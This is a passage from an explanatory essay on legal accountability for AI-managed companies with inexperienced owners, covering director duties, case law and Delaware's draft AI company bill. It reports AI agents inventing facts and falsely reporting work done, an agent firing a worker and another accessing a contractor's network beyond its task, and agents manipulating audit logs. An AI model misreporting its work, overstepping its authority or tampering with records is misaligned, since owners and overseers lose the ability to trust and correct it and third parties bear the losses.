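# AI-managed companies with inexperienced owners: who is accountable, and when the AI must consult the owner

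## What it means to hand a company's daily running to an AI

In an AI-managed company, an AI system runs the daily business. It orders stock, sets prices, answers customers, signs contracts and hires or dismisses staff, while the owners may do little more than provide the money. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, has opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm that are run this way, and a 2026 draft bill in Delaware would create a legal form for such companies. The owner doesn't need to have run a business before. This raises the questions of who is accountable when the AI's decisions go wrong, whether an inexperienced owner can supervise the AI at all, and what the AI should have to consult the owner about before acting.

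### How an AI manager works

An AI manager is an AI agent that runs a company's daily business. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools. It is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which by itself only generates text. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending-machine business for such agents to run. In the simulation, a program sends the model its goal, a description of each tool and the recent history of the business. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that amounts to "send this email to this address" or "check the money balance". The program carries out the call, adds the result to the history and sends it all back to the model, which generates the next call. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages.

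To order stock, the agent searched the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emailed the wholesalers to ask what they sold. It received replies the next simulated day and sent a second email with the quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the wholesaler to charge. A few days later, it received a message that the goods had arrived. For physical work, such as filling the machine, the agent had to instruct a second agent that stood in for a human worker. Larger operations also split the office work among several agents. Andon Labs uses a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

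From one round to the next, the model keeps only what the program shows it. In most of the *Vending-Bench* runs that was the last 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the agent also had a scratchpad and two databases for anything it would need later. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a note-taking tool to the AI shopkeeper it installed in its San Francisco office in 2025, because the shop's full history would have been too much for the model. Newer models can read far more at once, but a company that trades for years will outgrow any fixed limit. An AI manager therefore relies partly on its own notes about the company, and those notes can be wrong. The journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up called HurumoAI with AI agents. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, reports that once an agent had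 made something up, the invention stayed in its memory and came back later as fact.

The goal given to the AI can be very short. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions for Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, which called it the "owner" of a vending machine, gave it the task "to generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The word "owner" was just wording in the prompt and gave the software no legal status. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the Stockholm café's AI manager arranged electricity and internet contracts, food permits and job adverts from similarly brief instructions.

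Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where code written in advance fixes the steps, from agents, where the model chooses its steps as it goes. Older business software works like a workflow, while an AI that runs a company is an agent. The difference matters for supervision because an owner with enough patience could read through a workflow and learn everything it might do, but can list only an agent's tools, not what the model will do with them.

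An AI manager's operating authority, the set of actions it may take without asking anyone, depends largely on the tools it is given. In the later phase that Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, the AI shopkeeper could browse supplier websites but had no means of paying, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, can do much more. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna listed a bank account, procurement, email, a phone system, hiring and scheduling, and added that it could "technically" fire staff. That is a language model's description of its own powers, but Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* also mentions a debit card and a funded account.

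An AI manager with an email account can commit the company to pay even if the owner withholds the bank card, because in most legal systems an exchange of emails can make a binding contract.

### A café that owes more than it has

Take an invented café company, with figures chosen only for illustration. Its founder has never run a business, owns all of the shares and is the only director. The company has $50,000 in cash. Its AI manager, without asking the owner, signs a supply contract for $120,000 and dismisses a worker, who brings a claim and wins $40,000. If the whole contract price falls due as well, the company owes $160,000 and is $110,000 short. (In practice the gap might be smaller, since the café would get goods for its money, and a supplier who can resell undelivered goods usually has to give credit for that.)

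The dismissal has a real parallel at HurumoAI, where, according to Rock-Torcivia, the agent supervising the one human intern fired her by voicemail and then messaged her as if she still worked there. The AI manager can't pay out more than the $50,000 in the bank, but it can promise more than that in the contract.

### Owner, director, company

Shareholders own a company and directors run it. The British charity CPAG notes in *Director of a limited company* that one person does both in many small companies, as is the case at the café. The two roles are then easy to confuse, but most of the legal duties fall on the director. A nominal owner, who legally owns the company and leaves its running to the AI manager, may feel like an investor. If that person is also the sole director, they have considerably more legal duties than an investor does.

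Several other parties are involved besides these two roles. The provider is the business that builds or sells the AI model or the service that runs the company. There may be more than one provider, as when a laboratory trains the model and another firm, such as Polsia, sells a service that uses it to run companies. Staff take instructions from the AI manager, but it is not their employer. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers whom the AI manager picked for the San Francisco shop. Customers and suppliers deal with the company, perhaps without knowing that software wrote its emails.

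The company is a legal person. It can own assets, owe debts, commit wrongs and go to court in its own name, as the Chartered Governance Institute's *The limited company* sets out. Lawyers call this separate legal personality. The $120,000 is therefore the café company's debt, not the founder's. Under limited liability, an owner normally loses no more than the money they put into the company. If the café fails, the supplier and the worker have claims on whatever the company has left, but not on the founder's savings.

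According to CPAG's account of the British rules, a director can still have to pay personally if they gave a personal guarantee, or if an investigation after the company's failure finds that they acted improperly, for example by defrauding creditors, taking the company's money for themselves at creditors' expense, or trading while insolvent with no reasonable chance of recovery. A café founder who had personally guaranteed the supply contract would owe that money regardless of the AI manager's reasoning.

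A company can act only through others, so the law needs rules of attribution, which decide when someone's act counts as the company's. When people act for a company, many of these rules come from the law of agency. An agent is someone whom another person, the principal, authorises to act for them, and contracts the agent makes within that authority bind the principal. A contract outside that authority can also bind the principal if the principal led the other side to believe the agent had it. An employer is also generally liable for injuries and other wrongs that employees cause in the course of their work.

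An AI manager fits this scheme awkwardly, and the term "AI agent" adds to the confusion. Software is not an agent in the legal sense, because it is not a person who can hold authority or owe duties. A court can still reach a similar result by treating the software as the company's equipment, just as a car park's operator makes the sale when its machine sells a ticket. The café's supplier would argue that a signed order from the company's email account works the same way. That seems right for an ordinary order, but it is less clear for one so large or odd that the supplier should have wondered whether anyone intended it.

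Directors owe their company duties that lawyers usually group under care and loyalty. ASIC's *Managing your director obligations*, guidance from Australia's company regulator, describes the duty of care as the diligence a reasonable person would exercise in the same circumstances. That means staying informed about the business and its finances, asking questions when something is unclear, and acting on warning signs. Loyalty means acting in good faith in the company's interests rather than one's own. This applies even to a sole director who owns every share, because the company is a separate entity whose creditors and employees may need its cash.

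For the café, the duty of care matters most. ASIC tells directors that they cannot delegate responsibility for understanding the company's affairs, even when accountants or advisers help them. The British government guide *Running a limited company* takes much the same position. A director may hire other people to manage the company day to day but is still legally responsible for its records, accounts and performance. Both guides were written with human helpers in mind, but it would be strange if a director who cannot pass responsibility to a qualified accountant could pass it to software.

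### Four senses of accountability

People who want someone to be "accountable" for an AI manager may want quite different things.

They may want someone to pay for the harm. In the café the company pays first, until its $50,000 runs out. The AI manager cannot pay anything, because the account it spends from belongs to the company.

People who ask who is accountable may want someone to face punishment. British directors who neglect their responsibilities risk fines, prosecution and disqualification, which can last up to 15 years, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson in *Limited liability of directors*. These penalties work on people who have a reputation and a future income to protect. A provider can switch off or retrain an AI manager, but that prospect probably doesn't deter the software the way a ban deters a director.

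Accountability can also mean having to explain. When a British company goes into liquidation, its directors must hand over the company's papers and answer all questions about its activity, according to the government's *Director information hub*. The café's founder would have to explain a contract they had perhaps never read. They could ask the AI manager for its reasons, but a fluent account can be false. One of Ratliff's agents reported in detail a 40% improvement in mobile performance when no development work had been done. An action log, a lasting record of what the AI manager did, when, and on what information, is a better basis for the founder's explanation.

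The remaining sense is the ability to correct the AI manager, which means stopping it, reversing what it has done and keeping it from doing the same again. Anthropic's staff had this power over their shop. When the AI shopkeeper accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee was now the chief executive, the project's overseers took back control. A café founder could presumably switch the AI manager off too, but that would not cancel the supply contract, and only the underlying model's provider can change how the model behaves.

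These four can fall to different parties. The founder may have to explain what happened and may face a ban. The company pays what it can, and the supplier and the worker bear the rest of the loss. The party best placed to prevent a repeat may not be involved in the case. Much of the disagreement over AI-managed companies is about whether this division is acceptable.

### What an inexperienced owner cannot do

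Inexperience here means, first of all, being unable to read accounts, which is narrower than never having owned a shop. ASIC describes a sole director who keeps withdrawing money from her company while supplier invoices go overdue. The books record the withdrawals as a loan to her, so the financial statements may still show a positive balance when the company cannot pay its debts. The café's founder could be misled more simply, because the banking app would still show $50,000 the morning after the AI manager signs the $120,000 contract.

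The owner also doesn't know which laws apply. No single source lists every rule a company must follow, and the British *Director information hub* leaves directors to do their own research. A novice might not know that dismissing a worker raises a legal question. They could ask the AI manager, but their ability to check its work would then depend on the quality of its answer.

The hardest problem to remedy is probably that the owner cannot tell a good decision from a plausible one. An Anthropic employee proposed that the office shop agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The AI shopkeeper and the AI chief executive above it were both ready to go ahead. The chief executive's message named two suppliers, set a price of $0.65 a pound, calculated a total of $260 for 400 pounds and explained who would pay whom if the market moved. Then another employee mentioned the Onion Futures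 Act, a 1958 US law that bans this kind of contract. To anyone who had not heard of the Act, the message would have looked like competent work. Many experienced shopkeepers have not heard of it either, so experience reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

The café's founder should be compared with real small-company directors, who are often ignorant of the law. In an ASIC-commissioned survey of 400 small-business directors, one in three had little or no understanding of the consequences of breaching their obligations, and 22% had never looked up those obligations or taken advice on them from any source, although most felt confident that they understood them. An AI manager creates a new problem because first-time owners learn from doing the ordering, the payroll and the hiring. An owner who leaves all of that to the AI may know no more after three years than on the first day.

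There are broadly four positions on who should be liable for the café's $160,000 debt. The first is that the owner should be, experienced or not, because they chose to put an AI manager in charge. The second is that the debt should stay with the company and the owner's losses should be capped, provided the company holds enough money to meet its obligations. The third is that the arrangement itself is wrong and a capable human must stay in charge of the business. The fourth is that the providers should share the liability, because they built the software and sold it to someone who could not judge it.

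## The view that the owner answers, experienced or not

People who would hold the café's founder liable, experienced or not, point out that the founder would have kept the profits if the café had done well. They generally don't consider this a new idea. If a lorry's brakes fail and nobody had serviced it, the haulier has to answer for the crash, even if they know nothing about brakes.

Much of the argument rests on who had a choice. The founder decided whether an AI would run the café, how much money it could reach and which tools it had, and could have switched it off on any day. The supplier and the worker decided none of this. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from California's Senate Judiciary Committee, also gives an argument from incentives in support of a bill on AI liability. People who expect to pay for harm take precautions, while immunity gives them less reason to and leaves the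 loss with whoever they injure. Even a novice who can't check each decision an AI makes can give it a smaller budget or choose not to use it.

The word "owner" is ambiguous, because if the founder trades through a company, the company is the one that put the AI to work. In a moderate version of the view, the business pays, and the person in charge also pays if they neglected their duties. In a stronger version, the owner pays even if they were careful. Existing law mostly follows the moderate version, except for owners who never set up a company.

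### Blaming the software

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within days, but did not get it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. (Later accounts often attribute the "separate legal entity" wording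 to the airline, but Rivers used it to summarise an argument the airline barely explained.) He found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages.

The decision probably carries less weight than its fame suggests. The airline produced neither its contract terms nor any evidence about how the chatbot worked. Rivers also found the airline liable for negligence because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have done better. The chatbot only gave out information, whereas the café's AI manager made a contract. A supplier who sues on a contract has to prove only that the order counts as the company's, not that anyone was careless.

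California has since put the same idea into a statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by a 2025 bill, AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the staff analysis of the final bill, describes it as "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the defence, and the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it.

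The final version of the statute has a clause that preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else shares the fault. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had worried that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. Suppose the café's AI manager publishes a menu that omits an allergen, and a customer falls ill. A Californian café could not defend itself by arguing that the AI wrote the menu on its own, but it could argue that it had checked its menus with reasonable care, that a supplier had mislabelled the sauce, or that nobody could have foreseen the error.

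Foreseeability will probably cause trouble. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill aims to prevent defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but the new clause appears to allow that argument again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), written about an earlier version of the bill, treats AI as a tool like any other but concedes that autonomy strains the law of causation. At some point an AI will do things that its owner didn't want and that nobody can trace to a human design choice. Much depends on how specifically a court describes the harm. Although nobody could have predicted that particular menu, anyone could have predicted that a language model writing menus would sometimes get one wrong. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so the defence looks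 weak for an AI manager's routine errors.

So the software can't be held responsible in British Columbia or California, which leaves the question of which person or company should be. In *Moffatt*, the airline paid, not its shareholders. To hold the café's founder personally liable, a claimant will usually have to rely on the law on directors.

### The director who never looked

The facts of the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981) are close to those of an AI-managed company, except that the managers were a director's two sons. Pritchard & Baird was a reinsurance broker. It passed money between insurance companies that were sharing risks and kept a commission. Lillian Pritchard had been a director since 1959, and after her husband died in 1973 she was also the largest shareholder, with 48%. She visited the offices once, never read the annual accounts and did not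 know the basics of reinsurance. Her sons took clients' money out of the firm and recorded it as "shareholders' loans".

These loans grew from $509,941 in 1970 to $10,298,039 in 1975, the year the firm went bankrupt. Because the books listed the loans as assets, the balance sheets still showed the firm owning more than it owed. But the accounts were only three or four pages long, and they also showed a shortage of working capital (roughly, the money available for the coming year's bills) that grew almost exactly in step with the loans. A reader needed no training in reinsurance to wonder why a firm with $551,598 of brokerage income had lent its shareholders $10 million. Mrs Pritchard would have had to ask for the accounts, since one son had ordered that only he receive them.

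The firm's bankruptcy trustees sued her, and her estate took over the defence when she died. The trial court heard that she was old and grieving, sometimes drank too much and was dominated by her sons. It rejected this excuse, finding that she was competent to act and had never made the slightest effort to do a director's job. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that she was liable. The state's statute required directors to show the diligence, care and skill of ordinarily prudent people in similar positions. The court concluded from this that a director must gain at least a rudimentary understanding of the business and keep informed about its activities. Quoting a 1901 case, it held that a director who lacks the experience to do this "should either acquire the knowledge by inquiry, or refuse to act".

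The claimants also had to show that her neglect caused their losses. The court found that she could have prevented the bankruptcy by doing her duty, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. The judgment against her estate was about $10.4 million. Kesten and Kraakman (2025), in *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank*, describe this as liability for the entire loss. They read the case as restating the traditional majority view in American law that every director owes a minimum duty of attentiveness.

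*Francis* gives less support than it first seems to for the view that the owner answers. Mrs Pritchard was liable because she was a director, not because she owned 48% of the shares. The firm also held its clients' money in trust, whereas a café's director doesn't normally hold a supplier's money. The court stressed that directors generally have broad immunity and do not insure the company's activities.

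Thirty years later, the Federal Court of Australia applied the same reasoning to experienced directors in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011). The case concerned Centro, a property group whose 2007 accounts listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. The directors knew about the debts and guarantees, or should have known, but approved the accounts anyway. Justice Middleton described them as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but found that they had breached their duty of care. They could delegate the bookkeeping and the daily running of the business, but not the approval of the accounts, so each of them had to read the accounts, understand them and ask about anything that didn't fit. This applied even though they had no reason to distrust the people who prepared the figures.

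Middleton also cited a 1997 case in which the court heard that a director had left school at 14 and worked essentially as a market gardener. That court doubted that such facts could justify a lower standard. Middleton did list a director's experience and skills among the circumstances that matter, so the standard depends partly on the person, but a minimum applies to everyone.

English law has a similar rule about delegation. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses of more than £800 million. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), a case about disqualifying former Barings directors, the High Court accepted that directors may delegate tasks and trust competent staff to a reasonable extent, but held that they still have a duty to supervise how those tasks are carried out.

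None of the courts in these cases expected directors to inspect daily business, so the café's founder could hand over ordering, scheduling, bookkeeping and drafting accounts. The founder would still have to understand roughly how a café makes and loses money, read the accounts regularly and ask questions when something looks wrong.

For Middleton, reading accounts meant comparing them with what the director already knew about the company. Centro's directors knew a lot from years of board papers and meetings, but the nominal owner of an AI-managed company may know only what the AI manager has reported. The accounts will then match the owner's knowledge because both came from the AI manager, so the match is no evidence that the accounts are correct. The café's founder needs a second source, such as statements sent directly by the bank and the main suppliers, or an hour's conversation with the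 staff.

### Relying on an AI as one relies on an accountant

Directors who sensibly relied on competent people usually have a defence when those people turn out to be wrong. No court seems to have decided whether relying on an AI manager counts. Delaware's company statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers and employees, or on another person whom they reasonably believe to be an expert and whom the company chose with care. An AI manager is not an officer, an employee or a person, so it fits the wording badly. But if it keeps the books, its entries are arguably the company's records, and a director who relied on them might be protected.

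Australian courts put more weight on whether the reliance was reasonable. In *Healey* the Federal Court repeated a list of factors from an earlier case, and most of them apply fairly easily to reliance on software. They include whether a director can properly leave this kind of task to someone else, how risky the transaction is, what the director did to check, and whether anything should have made the director suspicious. Relying on an AI to place a weekly milk order would be reasonable. Relying on it to sign a $120,000 contract when the company has $50,000 would probably be unreasonable because of the risk alone, if the founder knew about the contract or should have arranged to know.

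Another factor on the list is whether the director honestly believes that the delegate is trustworthy and competent, which is difficult for a novice to judge. Someone hiring an accountant can look for a professional qualification, which shows that other accountants have examined the candidate. An AI manager has no equivalent, and the provider's advertising is weak evidence that it can be trusted. Published trials would be better, as would a few months of the AI's work checked by a bookkeeper. An accountant also owes the company a duty of care and often has insurance, so the company can try to recover its losses from bad advice. The AI owes no such duty, and people disagree about how much its provider should owe.

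Courts will probably treat an AI manager as a tool whose output a careful director checks more closely when the stakes are higher. A court that followed *Healey* would not excuse a founder who never read the accounts, even if it accepted the AI as the equal of a human finance officer. *Healey* did not excuse Centro's directors, who had human finance officers.

### Delaware's more forgiving courts

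A founder who incorporates in Delaware faces less risk than *Francis* suggests. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains that Delaware courts review directors' behaviour under a more forgiving standard than the one directors are supposed to meet, so a director can fall short of that standard and still win in court.

A large part of the difference comes from the business judgment rule. As *Wrongful Omissions by Corporate Directors* (2008) describes it, a Delaware court asks whether the directors were informed and free of conflicts, and whether they honestly believed the decision was in the company's interest, not whether the decision was a good one. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the rule is meant to let directors take risks without being second-guessed in hindsight.

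The rule helps a passive director less than one might expect, because it protects decisions and the café's founder made none about the supply contract. The founder's best argument is that appointing the AI manager was itself a business decision. That argument would be respectable if the founder had compared several services, read about their failures and set a spending limit, but not if the founder had just clicked through a sign-up page.

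The starting point for judging directors who failed to notice wrongdoing is *In re Caremark Intern. Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery decision on whether to approve a settlement. Under later Delaware cases that developed it, directors are liable if they made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they consciously ignored what their system reported. This is hard to prove. Cadwalader notes that most Delaware corporations also have a clause in their founding documents that frees directors from paying for breaches of duty, with exceptions that include disloyalty and conduct not in good faith.

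A Delaware director may therefore owe no damages for ordinary carelessness, but might still owe them for total neglect. A founder who skims the AI manager's weekly report and misunderstands it is probably safe. One who never opened a report is much closer to Mrs Pritchard, who might well have lost in Delaware too.

The founder owes these duties to the company and, as its only shareholder, is not going to sue themselves. A claim for breaching them becomes a real threat once the company is insolvent and someone else can pursue it for the creditors' benefit, as the bankruptcy trustees did in *Francis*.

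### The café under existing law

The café has $50,000 and owes $160,000. What the founder pays depends mostly on paperwork from before the AI manager started.

If the founder never formed a company, they are a sole proprietor, and no separate legal person owes the money. The founder is the buyer under the supply contract and the employer of the dismissed worker. Once the café's cash is gone, the other $110,000 must come from the founder's savings, car or house, subject to any relief bankruptcy gives. The founder owes the contract debt no matter how carefully they supervised the AI. For sole proprietors, then, the stronger version of the view that the owner answers is already the law.

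Now suppose a company runs the café, and the founder owns all the shares but someone else is the director. Limited liability then protects the founder. If the two creditors rank equally and the insolvency costs nothing, each receives 31.25 cents on the dollar. But the founder has to stay out of management. English and Australian law can treat a person as a director if they act as one, or if the appointed directors habitually follow that person's instructions. A founder who wrote the AI manager's instructions and holds the only password may have trouble showing that they were only an investor.

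In the original example, the founder is the sole shareholder and sole director. The creditors first receive the same shares of the $50,000, then look for ways to collect the rest from the founder personally. The simplest is a personal guarantee, which would let the supplier collect the unpaid part of its bill.

| Founder's position | Supplier receives | Worker receives | Founder pays beyond the café's $50,000 |
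|---|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietor with enough savings | $120,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| Shareholder only | $37,500 | $12,500 | $0 |
| Owner-director, no guarantee or breach of duty | $37,500 | $12,500 | $0 |
| Owner-director who guaranteed the supply contract | $120,000 | $12,500 | $82,500 |

The owner's guarantee does not protect the worker. Banks, landlords and large suppliers can insist on one before they deal with a small company, and many do, but a worker, or a customer who falls ill, is rarely in a position to ask. This is probably the best argument for making owners liable in more cases than they are now, because some of the people whom limited liability leaves without full payment never had a chance to bargain about it.

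Without a guarantee, the insolvent company's liquidator could claim that the founder breached the duty of care. The liquidator would have to show what a careful director would have done and that it would have prevented the loss. The café differs most from *Francis* on whether care would have prevented the loss. Mrs Pritchard's sons took the money over more than five years, and several sets of accounts recorded it. The AI manager signed the supply contract in one step, so a founder who read the accounts every month might still have learned of it too late. A better allegation is that a careful director would have set up the AI manager so that it could not commit the company to more than twice its cash without asking someone. Setting such a limit takes no business experience, so a novice would find it hard to explain why they hadn't set one.

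The British rule on trading while insolvent can also make the founder personally liable. It applies from when a director ought to have seen that the company could not recover, so the founder can't use not having opened the post as a defence. If an AI manager keeps placing orders for two months after the supply contract, the founder could have to pay towards the losses from that period. Limited liability doesn't protect the founder from claims over their own wrongs, either. If the founder personally switched off the allergen check on the menus, the customer who fell ill could sue the founder as well as the company.

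As a last resort, creditors can ask a court to "pierce the veil", which means treating the company's debts as the owner's. Courts seldom agree. They generally look for abuse of the company form, such as an owner who pays household bills from the company's account, and some American courts also consider whether the company ever had enough money for its kind of business. Knowing nothing about business is not abuse, but an AI manager could create some of the same evidence without anyone intending it, for instance if the owner connected a personal and a business account and the AI paid each bill from whichever had money in it.

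### The objection that novices can't do this

Critics can reply that novices cannot meet this standard. Centro's directors had long careers, finance staff and an audit committee, and they still approved accounts that misclassified A$1.5 billion. An experienced auditor testified for them that it would be "rare indeed" for non-executive directors to spot a failure to follow accounting policies. A first-time café owner reading an AI's fluent summary is unlikely to do better.

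Some legal scholars have made a related criticism of *Francis*. *Commentary on Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (2023) accompanies a new version of the judgment in a book that rewrites corporate cases from a feminist perspective. The new version still finds Mrs Pritchard negligent in her oversight, but not for failing to notice the financial problems, since nobody should have expected the family's figurehead to understand the intricacies of the business. The commentary adds that she was unpaid for the role and had little real power. That is a fair point about her, but it doesn't apply well to the café's founder, who would have taken all the profit and had all the power.

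Supporters of the view answer that the founder can hire help, learn or refuse to act. Hiring help is the most convincing of these. A bookkeeper working a few hours a month would notice unpaid invoices, or a "loan" that nobody was repaying. But the bookkeeper's fees would reduce the savings that made an AI manager attractive, and the bookkeeper would still see the contract only after it was signed.

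It is reasonable to ask an inexperienced owner to learn if the required level is as low as the courts describe. Middleton thought the financial concepts Centro's directors needed were not complicated, and Pritchard & Baird's accounts fitted on a few sheets of paper. But how much a novice can learn to catch in an AI's work is an empirical question, and if the answer is very little, this part of the reply fails.

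Refusing to act was easier for Mrs Pritchard than it would be for the founder. She could have resigned and left other directors in place. If a sole director resigns, the AI manager is left running a company with no director, and Delaware, for one, requires directors to be human. For the founder, refusing to act means switching the AI off or never starting it. That seems fair to require of someone who knows they lack the ability to do the job, but it is harder on someone whose provider advertised the service as needing no experience.

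The objection is therefore weaker than it looks against the moderate version of the view, under which owners must set a spending limit, have a second source of information and give the accounts some attention. It is much stronger against making owners pay however careful they were, because a novice who did all of this could still lose their house over a contract they had no realistic chance of stopping.

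Making the owner liable also does little for the creditors if the owner has no money. A founder who put all their savings into the café can't pay another $110,000, even if a court orders it, and someone with nothing left to lose has less reason to be careful. Delaware's draft bill would instead shield the owner and require the company to hold a minimum amount of money to pay claims.

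## The view that the company should answer and the owner's risk be capped

If the café's founder had hired a human manager who signed the same $120,000 contract, limited liability would normally have protected the founder's savings. People who want to cap the owner's risk see no reason to treat an AI manager differently. Some founders would never start a business if its failure could cost them their house. A founder also cannot approve everything signed on the company's behalf, whether by an AI or an employee.

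In exchange, the company would have to keep enough cash to pay its creditors. Ordinary private companies in Britain and the United States can usually start with almost no money, so a required minimum would be a significant change. Most of the argument depends on this minimum, because capping the owner's losses leaves suppliers, workers and customers to bear the rest.

### From software-run LLCs to the A-corp

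Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in articles from the mid-2010s that American law already lets software control a company through a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. In Bayern's arrangement, a person forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that binds it to act on a program's output, and then leaves. The LLC can still own property and sign contracts with no human left in it. Lawyers disagree about whether the LLC can continue after its only member leaves, since many LLC statutes dissolve a company that stays without members for long.

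John Nay, founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* that reached a similar conclusion. According to the summary in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), several states have no clear legal bar to a company that an AI agent runs alone. Both arguments concern gaps in existing law and don't show that anyone should use them. A company with no human behind it would leave creditors with nobody to pursue once its account was empty.

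*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, proposes a new legal form instead. It starts from the practical difficulty of working out which AI caused a harm. In the opening story, a householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AIs from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change.

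Arbel and colleagues divide this problem into two parts. "Thin" identity means connecting each AI action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity means telling AI actors apart from one another, so that a penalty applies to the system that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because AIs increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, and penalizing the human may not change what the AI does next.

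The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person with human owners and AI management. Each A-corp has a unique digital certificate, and an act counts as the A-corp's only if it is made with that certificate. The owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs. This addresses thin identity because every valid act can be traced to a registered owner, who would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

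Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, and the A-corp holds both. An AI that controls an A-corp therefore has a reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals, since others would spend the A-corp's resources on something else. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to become a unit that has stable goals and avoids fines because fines hinder those goals.

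For one café with one AI manager, ordinary company registration already achieves most of what thin identity is meant to achieve. Thick identity is more ambitious and harder to believe. It requires AIs to value the A-corp's money consistently enough for a fine to deter them, yet the article also describes AI goals as the product of training, prompts and memories that no human fully controls or observes. People therefore can't be sure what an AI is pursuing or whether a fine would hinder it.

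### Delaware's draft bill

Delaware has gone further than the academics by drafting a law. In July 2025 the state announced an AI "sandbox", which Delaware News (2025) describes as a supervised trial that temporarily eases some regulations. A state committee worked on the idea for a year. The result is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, 2026. One chapter would set up the sandbox, and another would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

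An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, and its manager must be an AI agent. It may have any lawful purpose except banking. Its public certificate of formation must name the member and include a "statement of purpose" that describes the business in reasonable detail. The draft rules out Bayern's ownerless company, since an AIC without a member must dissolve and one AIC cannot own another.

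Section 81-301 puts the AI manager in charge of the business and makes it the AIC's legal agent. Under existing law, the café's supplier would have to argue that software that places an order is like a machine that sells parking tickets, but against an AIC it could rely on the ordinary rules about what an agent may sign. *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, in the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, says those rules will probably bind an AIC even when its AI exceeds an internal limit, provided the other side had no way of knowing about the limit. So the AIC might still owe $120,000 even if the founder had written a $5,000 spending cap into the operating agreement.

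The AI manager must document every action it takes in a signed record, and the member may read any record the AIC keeps. In the sandbox, "records" include all the AI's inputs and outputs, and participants must keep them for at least two years after their participation ends. This comes close to a full action log, but its weakness is that the AI writes it. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs, and reports that critics ask how anyone could verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. A copy stored by the bank or the provider that the AI cannot edit would be much better evidence, but the draft does not require one.

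Section 81-103 deals with knowledge and intent, which many legal claims require. Fraud, for example, depends on what the wrongdoer knew. Under the draft, courts would presume that the AIC and its AI know any fact the AI possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. They would also presume that the AI intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would reasonably foresee.

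These presumptions are broad. The AI managers of Anthropic's office shop were ready to agree to the illegal onion contract, although the law against it was probably in their training data. An AIC in the same position would be presumed to know the law unless it could somehow prove that its AI could not have worked it out. This helps people who sue an AIC, but it doesn't attribute the AI's knowledge to the member, so a founder who had never heard of onion futures would not be presumed to know about them.

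### What the member can lose

Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, say that the member is not liable for the AIC's debts unless the member fails to capitalize the company or uses it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The text is more complicated than their summary.

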